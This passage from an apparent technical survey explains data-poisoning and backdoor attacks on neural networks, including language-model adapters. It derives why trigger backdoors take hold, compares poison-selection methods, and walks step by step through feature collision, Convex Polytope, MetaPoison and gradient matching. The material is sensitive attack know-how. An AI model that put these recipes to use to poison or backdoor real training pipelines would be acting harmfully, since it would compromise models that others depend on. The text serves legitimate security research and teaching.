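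The gradient of the loss on a poison is $-(1-p_j)\,x_j$. For a clean example it is some multiple of the clean input, which has no component along $v$. Averaged over $N$ training examples, with $P$ for the set of poisons, the gradient along the trigger is therefore

$$v\cdot\nabla L(w) = -\frac{s}{N}\sum_{j\in P}(1-p_j)$$

A probability $p_j$ is always below 1, so the right-hand side is negative at every $w$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it increases the weight on the trigger, $w_v=v\cdot w$, and the clean examples never counteract this increase.

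For example, a training set might have 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisons, with $s=1$, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. At the start, when the model gives every poison a probability of one half, the gradient along $v$ is −0.005. A batch contains one poison on average, but about 37% of batches contain none and leave $w_v$ unchanged. Each poison in a batch raises $w_v$ by about 0.0005. An epoch includes all 100 poisons, so $w_v$ rises by about 0.05 per epoch however the examples are shuffled.

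The push gets stronger as the model learns the true classes, because the model then assigns the poisons' labels a lower probability. Suppose the rest of the weights settle so that $w\cdot c_j=-5$, which gives the original image a 0.7% chance of class 1. The push roughly doubles, and after about 60 epochs $w_v$ reaches 5, where a triggered image has a 50% chance of class 1. Starting $w_v$ at 0.1 instead of −0.1 only makes it reach 5 about two epochs sooner.

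Most training programs also penalise large weights, so the claim that the sign never changes no longer holds. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ pulls the weight back towards zero by $\lambda w_v$. For $\lambda=0.0005$ and $w_v=5$, this pull is 0.0025, which equals the push from 50 poisons. In this toy model, long enough training gives a working backdoor in every run with more than 50 poisons and in no run with fewer, so the seed hardly matters.

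### From logistic regression to deep networks

This is less of an achievement than it looks. Penalised logistic regression has a single minimum, so every run would approach the same weights under any attack, however subtle. The gradient product from the TracIn score locates the gap. For a poison $z$ and a triggered test input $z'$ with the attacker's label, it is

$$\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z) = (1-p')(1-p)\;\nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

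where $f$ is the model's score before it becomes a probability. In logistic regression the last factor is just $x'\cdot x$, which includes the term $s^2$ from the shared trigger and does not depend on the weights at all. In a deep network $\nabla f$ depends on every layer, each run learns its own features, and nothing forces the product to be positive. A large, identical pattern probably produces similar gradients on different images in most runs, but that is a claim about networks which someone has to check.

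*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial proof. It shows that, for a linear classifier and a direction unused by the clean data, a single sufficiently strong poison guarantees the backdoor and leaves all predictions on clean data unchanged. In effect, the classifier splits into a clean part and a trigger part that don't interact. An attacker who knows of no unused direction can choose a random one, which is nearly orthogonal to the data in high dimensions, but the strength needed for the guarantee then grows with the size of the training set.

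Their extension to deep networks holds with high probability over the random starting weights, so it covers changes to the seed that sets those weights, but only under severe conditions. The layers must be very wide and have no bias terms, the weights must stay close to where they started, and training must follow a smooth path without batches, so the order of the data has no effect. In experiments on ordinary datasets, one poison gave perfect trigger success, averaged over ten random splits. However, the pattern added at test time could be huge. On CIFAR-10, its length as a vector was about four times that of the largest clean image.

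One might expect a stronger trigger in the training images to make a stronger backdoor. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove that this fails beyond a certain point, for linear models on idealised data with as many dimensions as examples, roughly speaking. With squared-error loss, the average weight on the trigger is approximately

$$\frac{A\,s}{B+C\,s^2}$$

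where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and depend on the data, the penalty and the share of poisons. The weight is positive at every strength, rises to a peak and then falls. In the toy example, a trigger of strength 10 fits the poisons once $w_v$ reaches 0.5. After that the push fades, and a sticker of strength 1 at test time adds only 0.5 to the score. Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard image network, averaged over 25 runs on two classes of CIFAR-10. Triggers also worked best there along directions in which the clean images vary least, as the theory predicts. The proofs themselves cover only linear models.

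An average over 25 runs can still hide runs that fail. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how visible backdoors are, reports the spread between runs. It retrained four attacks on ResNet-18 with four additional seeds. For three of them, including the BadNets patch and a blended pattern, trigger success varied by less than 0.5 percentage points. That is very stable compared with the classification of the bird image that half of 300 networks classified as a dog. But the attacks poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, which is far above any likely threshold for success, so the result doesn't show how runs behave near that threshold.

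Some backdoors do depend on the seed. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) covers organisations that train a model together while each holds different features of the same examples. Some attacks in this setting worked with one seed and failed with another, or worked after one epoch and failed after the next. The attacker controls only some of the features, which is very different from being able to stamp and relabel whole examples.

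### Which examples to poison

In many experiments, the seed also determines which examples are poisoned. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which plants backdoors in small add-on weights for a language model, uses a single seed to set the starting weights, the order of the data and the choice of examples to poison. In a sweep with one seed, trigger success was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. This jump could be a sharp threshold like the one in the toy model or it could be luck, and one seed is not enough to tell which.

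A simple trigger does not guarantee a reliable attack when there are few poisoned examples, because success can depend heavily on which examples are used. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Different sets of poisons from the same pool gave trigger success rates from 3% to 80%, even though the trigger, the planted behaviour, the clean data and the number of poisons were all fixed.

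*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to optimise which samples to poison. It scores each poison by its forgetting events, which occur when the network gives the poison the attacker's label at one point in training and a different label at the next. In a test on CIFAR-10, 66% of the poisons had no forgetting events. Removing the least-forgotten 40% of the poisons barely lowered trigger success, while removing poisons at random lowered it from the start.

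One possible reason is that, in the formula for the push, a poison the model already fits with confidence has $1-p_j$ near zero and contributes almost nothing, while one it keeps forgetting continues to contribute. This explanation is incomplete. The formula also implies that pictures least like the attacker's class should push hardest, but when that class was "truck", the method of Xia and colleagues picked mostly cars. The mix of classes does not explain why the selection worked either, since random poisons with the same mix did no better than other random poisons.

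Xia and colleagues' method trains a surrogate on a random set of poisons, drops those with the fewest forgetting events, refills the set at random and retrains from scratch, for ten rounds. When the victim's settings matched the surrogate's, the selected sets needed 25% to 53% fewer poisons on CIFAR-10 than random sets for the same trigger success. Xia and colleagues then changed the architecture, optimiser, batch size and learning rate. The reduction was still 14% to 59% on CIFAR-10, and 9% to 49% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. A new architecture needs new starting weights, so these tests also cover a change of seed. It may help that a poison must stay forgettable in several separate trainings to survive all ten rounds. For the matched settings, however, they compared the best of 3 selected sets with the best of 30 random ones, which equalises computing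 time but gives no average over seeds.

Later work disagrees about how well such selections transfer. According to *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023), poisons selected on a surrogate can be less effective when the victim trains differently. It proposes instead choosing a varied set of images that change little when the trigger is added. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) keeps the surrogate but selects poisons with a high loss while training the surrogate to fit them, which is meant to avoid overfitting to one model. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) refines the forgetting method and links efficient poisons to low curvature of the loss. These findings are compatible if a mismatch between surrogate and victim reduces the gain from selection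 without removing it, which is consistent with the wide range in Xia and colleagues' figures.

Scoring examples one at a time also runs into the masking problem again, because the twenty best poisons may all be nearly the same picture. *Diversity Matters* (2026) therefore drops both the scores and the surrogate, so its selection doesn't depend on a surrogate's seed. The method takes features from a fixed pretrained network, groups the candidate images into one cluster per poison, and picks the image nearest the centre of each cluster. It had the highest mean trigger success of seven methods in all six combinations of dataset and trigger, averaging 96.3% at very low poison budgets and beating the best rival by 4.6 points on average. The selection method in *Pick Your Poison* also evaluates whole sets, and it beat the strongest influence-based selections by 30 points on average.

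### The price of a simple trigger

Both the pattern and the false labels are visible in the training data, but the pattern is easier to hide. Chen and colleagues could blend it faintly into the training images and show the model a stronger version later. At 20% strength, the random noise was hard to notice, while the cartoon cat showed up like a watermark. The researchers also tried discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image, but this removed none of the poisons in the two attacks they tested it against.

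The labels are harder to disguise. Fifty-seven poisons are about one in 10,000 images in the whole face collection, but they are all labelled with one person's name. The average person there has around 470 pictures, so about one in nine pictures under that name would show somebody else. A reviewer who opened that folder would probably notice, but the outlier test and a count of images per label don't check whether the faces match.

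In a clean-label attack, where poisoned images keep their correct labels, the initial push towards using the trigger is much weaker. In the toy model, an image that truly belongs to class 1 might have a score of 5 without the trigger. Then $1-p_j$ is 0.0067, compared with 0.9933 for the mislabelled image, so the push is about 150 times weaker. The direction of this effect, at least, matches what happens in practice. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) notes that random selection has been enough for attacks with false labels, whereas clean-label attacks are more difficult and benefit from a careful choice of examples. For hidden-trigger backdoors, which also keep the pattern out of the training images, the attacker has to optimise the poisons against a surrogate model.

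## Why do poisons made on one model fail on the next, and how does averaging help?

An attacker who uses neither a visible trigger nor a false label has to find small pixel changes to training images that will make a network trained on them misclassify the target. To find these changes, the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model, whose weights will differ from the victim's. The early clean-label attacks avoided most of this mismatch because their victims reused a network that the attacker also had.

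### Copying the target's features

The last layer of a classifier is linear. It computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers that the earlier layers produce from the image. These numbers are the image's features, $f(x)$. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, which starts from an ordinary image $b$ of the class that the attacker wants the target $t$ to receive. The poison is the solution of

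$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the poison's features towards the target's, the second keeps the image close to the original, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. If $b$ is an image of a dog and $t$ an image of a fish, the poison still looks like a dog, so a person labels it "dog", but its features are almost those of the fish. When the victim trains a new last layer on top of $f$, that layer learns to label the poison "dog". The target has nearly the same features, so it usually gets the same label.

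Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a pretrained image network. The victim trained only its last layer, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus one poison. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets, whereas an earlier attack by Koh and Liang, based on influence functions, had a 57% success rate on the same task. The last layer started from random weights in each run, but this made little difference because training a single layer is a convex problem, and this layer had 2,048 weights for only 1,801 images, so every run could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% success in general.

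The attack became much harder once the victim trained all the layers. This test used a small version of AlexNet, an older image network, starting from pretrained weights that the attacker knew. The boundary between the classes hardly moved, whereas in the frozen network it had rotated by 23 degrees on average to include the poison in its labelled class. Training instead changed the early layers until the poisoned frog's features were back among those of other frogs, while the target, an airplane, stayed among the airplanes. The poison had exploited flaws in the early layers, and training on it corrected them.

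To keep poison and target together, one attack blended a copy of the target into each poison at 30% opacity and used 50 poisons made from different photographs. This worked on about 60% of targets when the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog. The blended copy probably helps because it gives the poisons real visual content from the target, which the network cannot remove by correcting a flaw. It also makes the poisons easier for a person to spot.

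When a victim trains a network from scratch, it has no fixed features for the attacker to copy in advance, so the attacker can only give the poison image features similar to the target's in a surrogate network. A network that starts from different random weights will learn different features, and the two images may be far apart under those features.

### Surrounding the target in several networks

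Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, kept the pretrained network but hid its weights from the attacker. They argue that a collision asks for too much, since the poison has to match hundreds or thousands of features at once, and has to do so again in a network that the attacker has never seen. Their attack, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target instead. It aims for

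$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,f(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1$$

so that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. Any linear last layer that gives all the poisons the same label must then give it to the target too. For two classes the proof takes one line. If $w$ and $b_0$ are the layer's weights and offset, then

$$w\cdot f(t)+b_0=\sum_{j} c_j\big(w\cdot f(p_j)+b_0\big)$$

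and an average of positive scores is positive. The poisons can be a long way from the target and from one another, provided they surround it.

To make this hold in an unknown network, Zhu and colleagues optimised the poisons on many surrogates together. With $f^{(i)}$ for the features of surrogate $i$, they minimised

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert f^{(i)}(t)-\sum_j c^{(i)}_j f^{(i)}(p_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert f^{(i)}(t)\rVert^2}$$

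The coefficients $c^{(i)}_j$ may differ between surrogates, so the target can lie at a different place among the poisons in each. Dividing by the length of the target's feature vector stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. The attack used 18 surrogates, three for each of six architectures. It also kept dropout on while making the poisons, so each step used a slightly different random version of every surrogate without using more memory.

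The victim networks were trained with different seeds from the surrogates, and some had architectures that no surrogate had. Each victim's features were frozen, and a new last layer was trained on 500 images, five of them poisons. Against most victims, Convex Polytope succeeded in about half of the attempts or more, while feature collision with the same surrogates never exceeded 50%. But the perturbation bound was 25.5, about three times the bound in the dog-and-bird experiments.

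When victims fine-tuned all the layers of their models, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero. It was exactly zero against ResNet50, even though the attacker had used that architecture as a surrogate. Surrounding the target at several depths of the network, instead of only before the last layer, raised the success rate back above 60% for models whose architecture was among the surrogates.

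Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that the optimisation objective stops improving once the target enters the region between the poisons. The target therefore tends to end up just inside the edge, where a small difference in the victim's features can put it outside. They fixed every coefficient at $1/k$, which holds the target near the centre. On average, this improved success by about 7% when the victim trained only the last layer and by about 27% when it trained the whole network. It was also more than ten times faster, because it did not have to search for coefficients.

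They applied the same idea to the photograph of the target. An attacker who wants a certain car misclassified doesn't know which picture of it the model will receive. Optimising the poisons against several pictures of the same object raised the success rate on new pictures of it to about 50%, a gain of over 16%, without using more poisons.

### How much of this survives in a fair test?

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, suspected that published success rates depended heavily on convenient settings. They first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting, then changed one condition at a time. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten trained networks, a target and the images to poison. Most of the figures come from 100 trials. The table gives success rates for two of the attacks.

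| Setting | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% |
| Pretraining with data normalisation and augmentation | 42% | 37% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Victim has an architecture the attacker did not use | 4% | 16% |
| Mirror image of the target at test time | 7% | 40% |

Both attacks depend on details that a real attacker would rarely control. Convex Polytope tolerates a tighter perturbation bound much better than the other attack, but both nearly fail on an unseen architecture.

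Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that keeps these conditions the same for every attack. The bound is 8, and all attacks get the same random targets and images. In the fine-tuning test, the victim freezes features pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and trains a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. The attacker has one pretrained network, and the victim uses either that network or one of two others. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains on all of CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, and the score is the average over three architectures.

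Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of the fine-tuning trials when the victim used the attacker's network, and in 8.5% when the victim used a different one. When the victim trained from scratch, feature collision succeeded in 1.3% of trials, Convex Polytope in 0.7% and Bullseye Polytope in 2.3%. These rates are close to chance. A clean network that misclassifies 5% of test images and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes would give the attacker's label about 0.6% of the time. Gradient matching, which was designed for victims that train from scratch, succeeded in 26% of trials.

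Bullseye Polytope's result on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, is an exception. The attack succeeded in 44% of the 25 from-scratch trials. With so few trials the standard error is about ten percentage points, but chance can't explain a rate that high. The budget may have helped, because the 250 poisons all came from one class of 500 images, so the attacker altered half of that class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. But feature collision had the same budget and succeeded in only 4% of trials, so the budget cannot be the whole explanation.

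Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested averaging directly in their benchmark. With 250 poisons in the fine-tuning set, feature collision succeeded in 93% of trials on the attacker's own network and 17% on unfamiliar ones. When they made the poisons on several architectures together, the poisons fitted the attacker's network less closely and success there fell to 79%, but success on unfamiliar networks rose to 69%.

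### What does knowing the starting weights give the attacker?

These comparisons change both the architecture and the seed. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, came closer to isolating the seed, although their poisons have false labels and their networks are tiny. They trained the networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, and the attacker wanted the networks to misread 1s.

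The attack first picks a complete set of weights with the desired fault. It then repeatedly trains a model on the data so far and adds the training example whose loss under the current model exceeds its loss under the chosen weights by the most. For convex models, the victim provably converges to the chosen weights. The proof does not cover neural networks, and the attack at first failed on them. Even a simple baseline that relabels random images gave very different error rates from run to run with the same number of poisons.

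Suya and colleagues therefore removed the batches, so that every training step used the whole dataset, and gave the attacker the victim's starting weights. They also restricted the poisons to real images with false labels. The attack then beat the baseline by a wide margin. When they hid the starting weights again and trained victims from ten different seeds, the attack still beat the baseline, but it was less effective and its results varied widely. They suggest that some starting weights already make errors on 1s more likely, which would make those networks easier to poison.

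This result is compatible with the one-bit experiment of Summers and Dinneen, which suggested that knowing only the starting weights would help an attacker little. Training here didn't use batches, so there was no random batch order, and knowing the starting weights meant knowing nearly everything about the run. The result shows how much a complete prediction of training would help an attacker, but a real attacker won't have one.

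### Writing the attack as an average

Imitating features is an indirect way to attack, because what the attacker wants is a low adversarial loss at the end of the victim's training. Let $D_c$ be the clean data, $P$ the poisons and $z'$ the target with the attacker's label. The direct version of the problem, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, is

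$$\min_{P}\; L\big(z';\theta^*(P)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(P)=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D_c\cup P;\theta)$$

with the poisons kept within the perturbation bound. It is a bilevel, or two-level, problem. The attacker minimises over the poisons, but the quantity to be minimised depends on weights that come from another minimisation, which the victim carries out. Even to evaluate one candidate set of poisons exactly, the attacker would have to train a network on it.

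The formula also treats $\theta^*(P)$ as one definite set of weights, when a neural network ends up somewhere else in every run. Replacing it with the result of training under the random choices $\xi$, and averaging, gives

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[L\big(z';\theta(D_c\cup P,\xi)\big)\Big]$$

This is the same as choosing the poisons with the largest expected group influence on the target. By the definition of influence,

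$$\bar{\mathcal I}(P,z')=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[L\big(z';\theta(D_c,\xi)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[L\big(z';\theta(D_c\cup P,\xi)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average adversarial loss of networks trained without the poisons. Changing $P$ does not affect it, so minimizing the second term maximizes the influence.

The equivalence holds only for a fixed target and a fixed set of clean data. An attacker choosing among several birds has to consider each bird's starting adversarial loss as well as the poisons' influence on it. If clean networks already come close to classifying a bird as a dog, its loss starts low and needs only a small reduction. The equivalence also concerns the influence of the whole group, not of each poison separately. Near-copies mask one another's effects, so 500 poisons with high individual scores may not form the best set of 500.

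Nor does the lowest mean loss guarantee the highest success rate. Huang and colleagues used an adversarial loss that compares the network's scores $s$ for the classes:

$$\ell=\max_{k\neq a}s_k-s_a$$

where $a$ is the attacker's class. The attack succeeds exactly when $\ell<0$, so the success rate is the probability of that event over training runs. For illustration, suppose $\ell$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The success rate is then $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

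| Mean loss | Standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| −1 | 2 | 69% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 98% |

Variation between runs helps an attacker whose poisons are too weak on average and hurts one whose poisons are strong enough. Lowering the mean raises the success rate as long as the spread stays the same, so the mean is a sensible substitute for the success rate. The mean is also more practical to optimise, because the gradient of the success rate is zero nearly everywhere. Each run either succeeds or fails, and a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the outcome.

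### MetaPoison, step by step

Huang and colleagues estimate the average without fully training any network. Their method, MetaPoison, inserts the poisons into partly trained surrogates, simulates a couple more training steps, and changes the poisons' pixels to lower the adversarial loss after those steps.

1. The attacker starts 24 surrogates from different random weights and trains each for a different number of epochs, so that together they cover the early stages of training.
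2. For each surrogate, the attacker copies the weights and trains the copy for two steps on data that includes the current poisons.
3. The attacker measures the adversarial loss of each copy on the target and averages the 24 values.
4. The gradient of this average with respect to the poisons' pixels shows how to change them. The attacker takes a step in that direction and clips any change that exceeds the perturbation bound.
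5. The copies are no longer needed. Each original surrogate trains for one more epoch on clean data, and a surrogate that has reached the end of the range begins again from new random weights.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 sixty times. For one surrogate with weights $\theta_0$, the two look-ahead steps are

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D_c\cup P;\theta_0)$$

$$\theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D_c\cup P;\theta_1)$$

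and, leaving out the details of the optimiser, the update to the poisons is

$$P\leftarrow P-\beta\,\nabla_P\,\frac{1}{24}\sum_{m=1}^{24}L\big(z';\theta_2^{(m)}\big)$$

where $\beta$ is now the size of the step on the pixels. The poisons affect $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ through the training gradients, so the attacker has to differentiate through both training steps.

A single look-ahead step shows the connection with influence most clearly. If the learning rate is small, then

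$$L(z';\theta_1)\approx L(z';\theta_0)-\alpha\,\nabla L(z';\theta_0)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{train}}(D_c\cup P;\theta_0)$$

To lower the left-hand side, the poisons must increase the dot product of the target's gradient and the training gradient, which TracIn sums over checkpoints. The staggered surrogates serve as the checkpoints, and because they start from different weights, the average covers many runs instead of one. With two steps, the formula also includes how the second step changes the effect of the first, as in unrolled differentiation.

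The staggering matters because a victim trained from scratch is exposed to the poisons at every stage of training, starting from random weights. Restarting the surrogates adds more sets of starting weights to the average. If each surrogate restarts after about 24 epochs, sixty rounds cover roughly 80 sets instead of 24. Making 500 poisons this way took about six hours on one graphics processor.

However, the estimate is incomplete because the surrogates themselves train only on clean data, and the poisons are used only on short-lived copies of them. A victim trains on the poisons from the start, so its weights gradually leave the region that the surrogates cover.

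### Does the averaging work?

When Huang and colleagues used one surrogate network instead of 24, the poisons were fitted to that network's weights at one epoch and did not work on new networks. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24.

Restarting the surrogates seems to matter less. Over 100 victim runs, success averaged 60% with restarts and 51% when each surrogate kept its original starting weights. If each figure comes from 100 independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, so the nine-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Restarts would plausibly add only a modest gain, since the version without them already averaged over 24 different starting points.

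With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 72% of the ResNet20 victim models classified the target bird as a dog. That figure covers ten birds, each with its own set of poisons and six victim models. It therefore mixes variation between seeds with variation between targets. It could mean that every bird was misclassified in most runs, or that seven birds were always misclassified and three almost never were.

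Attack success varies widely between targets. In a separate test on 20 airplanes, Huang and colleagues found that the choice of photograph mattered more than the choice of classes. Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on 900 combinations of an airplane and a false label, with eight victims for each. The average success rate was 79%, but in 17% of the combinations the attack succeeded on fewer than 40% of the victims. In 59% it succeeded on all eight, so for most combinations in that test the seed made no difference to the outcome.

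Clean networks can be used to predict which targets are easy to attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks from different starting weights and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all networks and epochs. The attack succeeded in about 94% of trials on images that the networks often got wrong, but the rate fell as low as 47% for some classes on images that they nearly always got right. An attacker who can choose the target will therefore do best with an image whose predicted label already changes from run to run, such as the one that only 36% of Jordan's networks classified correctly.

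MetaPoison's poisons also worked, to varying degrees, under training conditions that the surrogates had not covered. Random cropping and flipping, or a large change in the learning rate or batch size, lowered success only somewhat. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and may have kept the poisons from fitting one model too closely. The method averaged over starting weights and epochs but used only one architecture at a time, so it did not optimise the poisons to work on other architectures.

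In the hardest of these tests, MetaPoison uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hid its architecture and training settings. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of the 20 models trained. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues did not include MetaPoison, so the attack has no score under the same conditions as the others.

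The poisons work by moving the target across the decision boundary during training, not by feature collision. When Huang and colleagues plotted the features of a fine-tuned victim, the poisons were far from the target before training and did not even lie among images of the target's class. Because the method refers only to the final loss, the attacker can also aim for outcomes that don't depend on resemblance. Huang and colleagues altered 10% of the data, all of it photographs of birds, and made all 20 victims classify a particular bird as something other than a bird.

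MetaPoison does not fully solve its own optimisation problem. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and gave the victims only 500 of them. These 500 lowered the adversarial loss more than 500 poisons made as a group of that size from the same photographs. The direct optimisation therefore did not find the 500 poisons with the highest expected influence, since no subset could have beaten them. Huang and colleagues suggest that having more adjustable pixels makes the optimisation easier, much as extra weights make a network easier to train. The result also means that an attack can still work when most of the poisons never reach the dataset.

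### Why look only two steps ahead?

Huang and colleagues give three reasons for using only two steps in the calculation, although a victim in these experiments trains for 80,000. First, they cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the calculation short shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept. Second, they cite work showing that rounding errors grow with every additional step, so a longer calculation can make the gradient worse. Third, an exact gradient for one set of starting weights and one order of the data would fit the poisons to that run, but they have to work in others.

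The first of these reasons depends on the shape of the loss. Where the loss is almost flat, earlier pushes on the weights hardly fade, so pushes from thousands of steps can add up, and a two-step calculation captures almost none of this. The poisons' effect does build up far beyond what the attacker measures. In a test with 10% of the data poisoned, the average loss two steps ahead fell from about 9 to about 4 within 25 rounds and then stayed there. The poisons failed by the attacker's own measure, because this loss never went below zero. Yet victims trained to the end on those poisons often misclassified the target, and did so more often as the attacker continued up to 200 rounds.

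The results only weakly support the argument that long look-aheads fit one run too closely. One look-ahead step gave clearly worse poisons, two to nine steps gave about the same success rate, and twelve did slightly better. If longer look-aheads led to overfitting, success should have started to fall in that range. It may still fall beyond twelve steps, though averaging over 24 surrogates may already prevent most of the overfitting. The strongest argument for two steps is then that they need less computation. The work for each update grows in proportion to the number of steps, and differentiating through the whole of training would multiply it by tens of thousands.

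## How does gradient matching poison models the attacker has never seen?

MetaPoison averages over 24 surrogates and differentiates through simulated training steps. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. It proposes an attack that takes much less, because it needs only one trained surrogate and simulates no training.

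An attacker who could add anything to the training set would add the target image with the false label. Whenever the victim trained on that image, the gradient would push the weights towards giving the target that label. A clean-label attacker can't add such an image, but can use gradient matching, which alters other images until their gradients push the weights in the same direction.

### The objective

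Let $z'$ again be the target with the attacker's label, and let each poison be a correctly labelled image $z_j$ plus a small perturbation $\delta_j$. The gradient that would teach a network the attacker's label, and the summed gradient of the poisons, are

$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\nabla L(z';\theta),\qquad g_P(\theta)=\sum_{j\in P}\nabla L(z_j+\delta_j;\theta)$$

Ideally, the average gradient of the poisons would equal $g_{\text{adv}}$ at all the weights the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible, because the lengths of gradients change so much during training, and they match only the direction. They take a network that has already trained on clean data, hold its weights $\theta^*$ fixed, and adjust the perturbations to minimise

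$$\mathcal{B}(\delta,\theta^*)=1-\frac{g_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\cdot g_P(\theta^*)}{\lVert g_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\rVert\,\lVert g_P(\theta^*)\rVert}$$

while keeping every perturbation within the bound. The value is 0 if the two gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed.

The fraction is the gradient cosine, the simplest influence score, applied to the poisons as a group. One poison's gradient can point in a different direction as long as the others compensate. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that the gradient cosine agreed better between runs than any other score they tried, which is encouraging for an attacker with only one surrogate. But they measured this on ordinary images in tiny networks, and an image optimised against one set of weights could easily behave differently.

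Gradient matching saves computation because its formula contains only the target and the poisons. The work for each update therefore grows with the poison budget, not with the size of the dataset. The attacker can also download a trained network instead of training one. The attacker uses some of the time saved to repeat the optimisation from several random starting perturbations and keeps the set with the best alignment.

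### When does alignment lower the adversarial loss?

The victim never minimises the adversarial loss on purpose. Proposition 1 in the paper gives conditions under which ordinary training lowers it anyway. Suppose the victim uses gradient descent on the whole dataset, with training gradient $g_{\text{train}}$, learning rate $\alpha_k$ at step $k$, and an angle $\gamma_k$ between $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{adv}}$. Suppose also that the adversarial loss is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most $M$ for each unit of distance the weights move. Then

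$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\alpha_k\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2M\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert^2$$

The middle term is the fall in adversarial loss if the slope stayed constant over the step, and the last term limits how much of that fall the curvature can undo. The loss is sure to fall if

$$\alpha_kM<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert}$$

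The proposition asks for slightly more, with the right-hand side multiplied by a constant below 1. (The paper's main text prints the ratio of the two lengths upside down, but the proof has it this way round.)

If the cosine is 0.1 and the two gradients are equally long, the condition requires $\alpha_kM$ to be below 0.1, which means very small steps. If the adversarial gradient is instead 20 times as long as the training gradient, $\alpha_kM$ can be as high as 2. The condition is therefore easiest to satisfy late in training, when a network that fits nearly all its data but still gives the target another label would have a short training gradient and a long adversarial one.

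According to the second part of the proposition, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards. This part is less secure because the proof assumes that every step is about as long as the condition allows. A victim model that already fits its data takes shorter and shorter steps, and may stop while the gradient of the adversarial loss is not yet zero. Even a zero gradient would not prove that the loss is low.

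Geiping and colleagues name the alignment as their strongest assumption. The attacker optimises it at one set of weights, $\theta^*$, but needs it to hold throughout the victim's training from a random start. The proposition also concerns the gradient of all the training data, whereas the attacker aligns only the gradient of the poisons, which are about 1% of the data. The gradient of the other 99% may point the opposite way.

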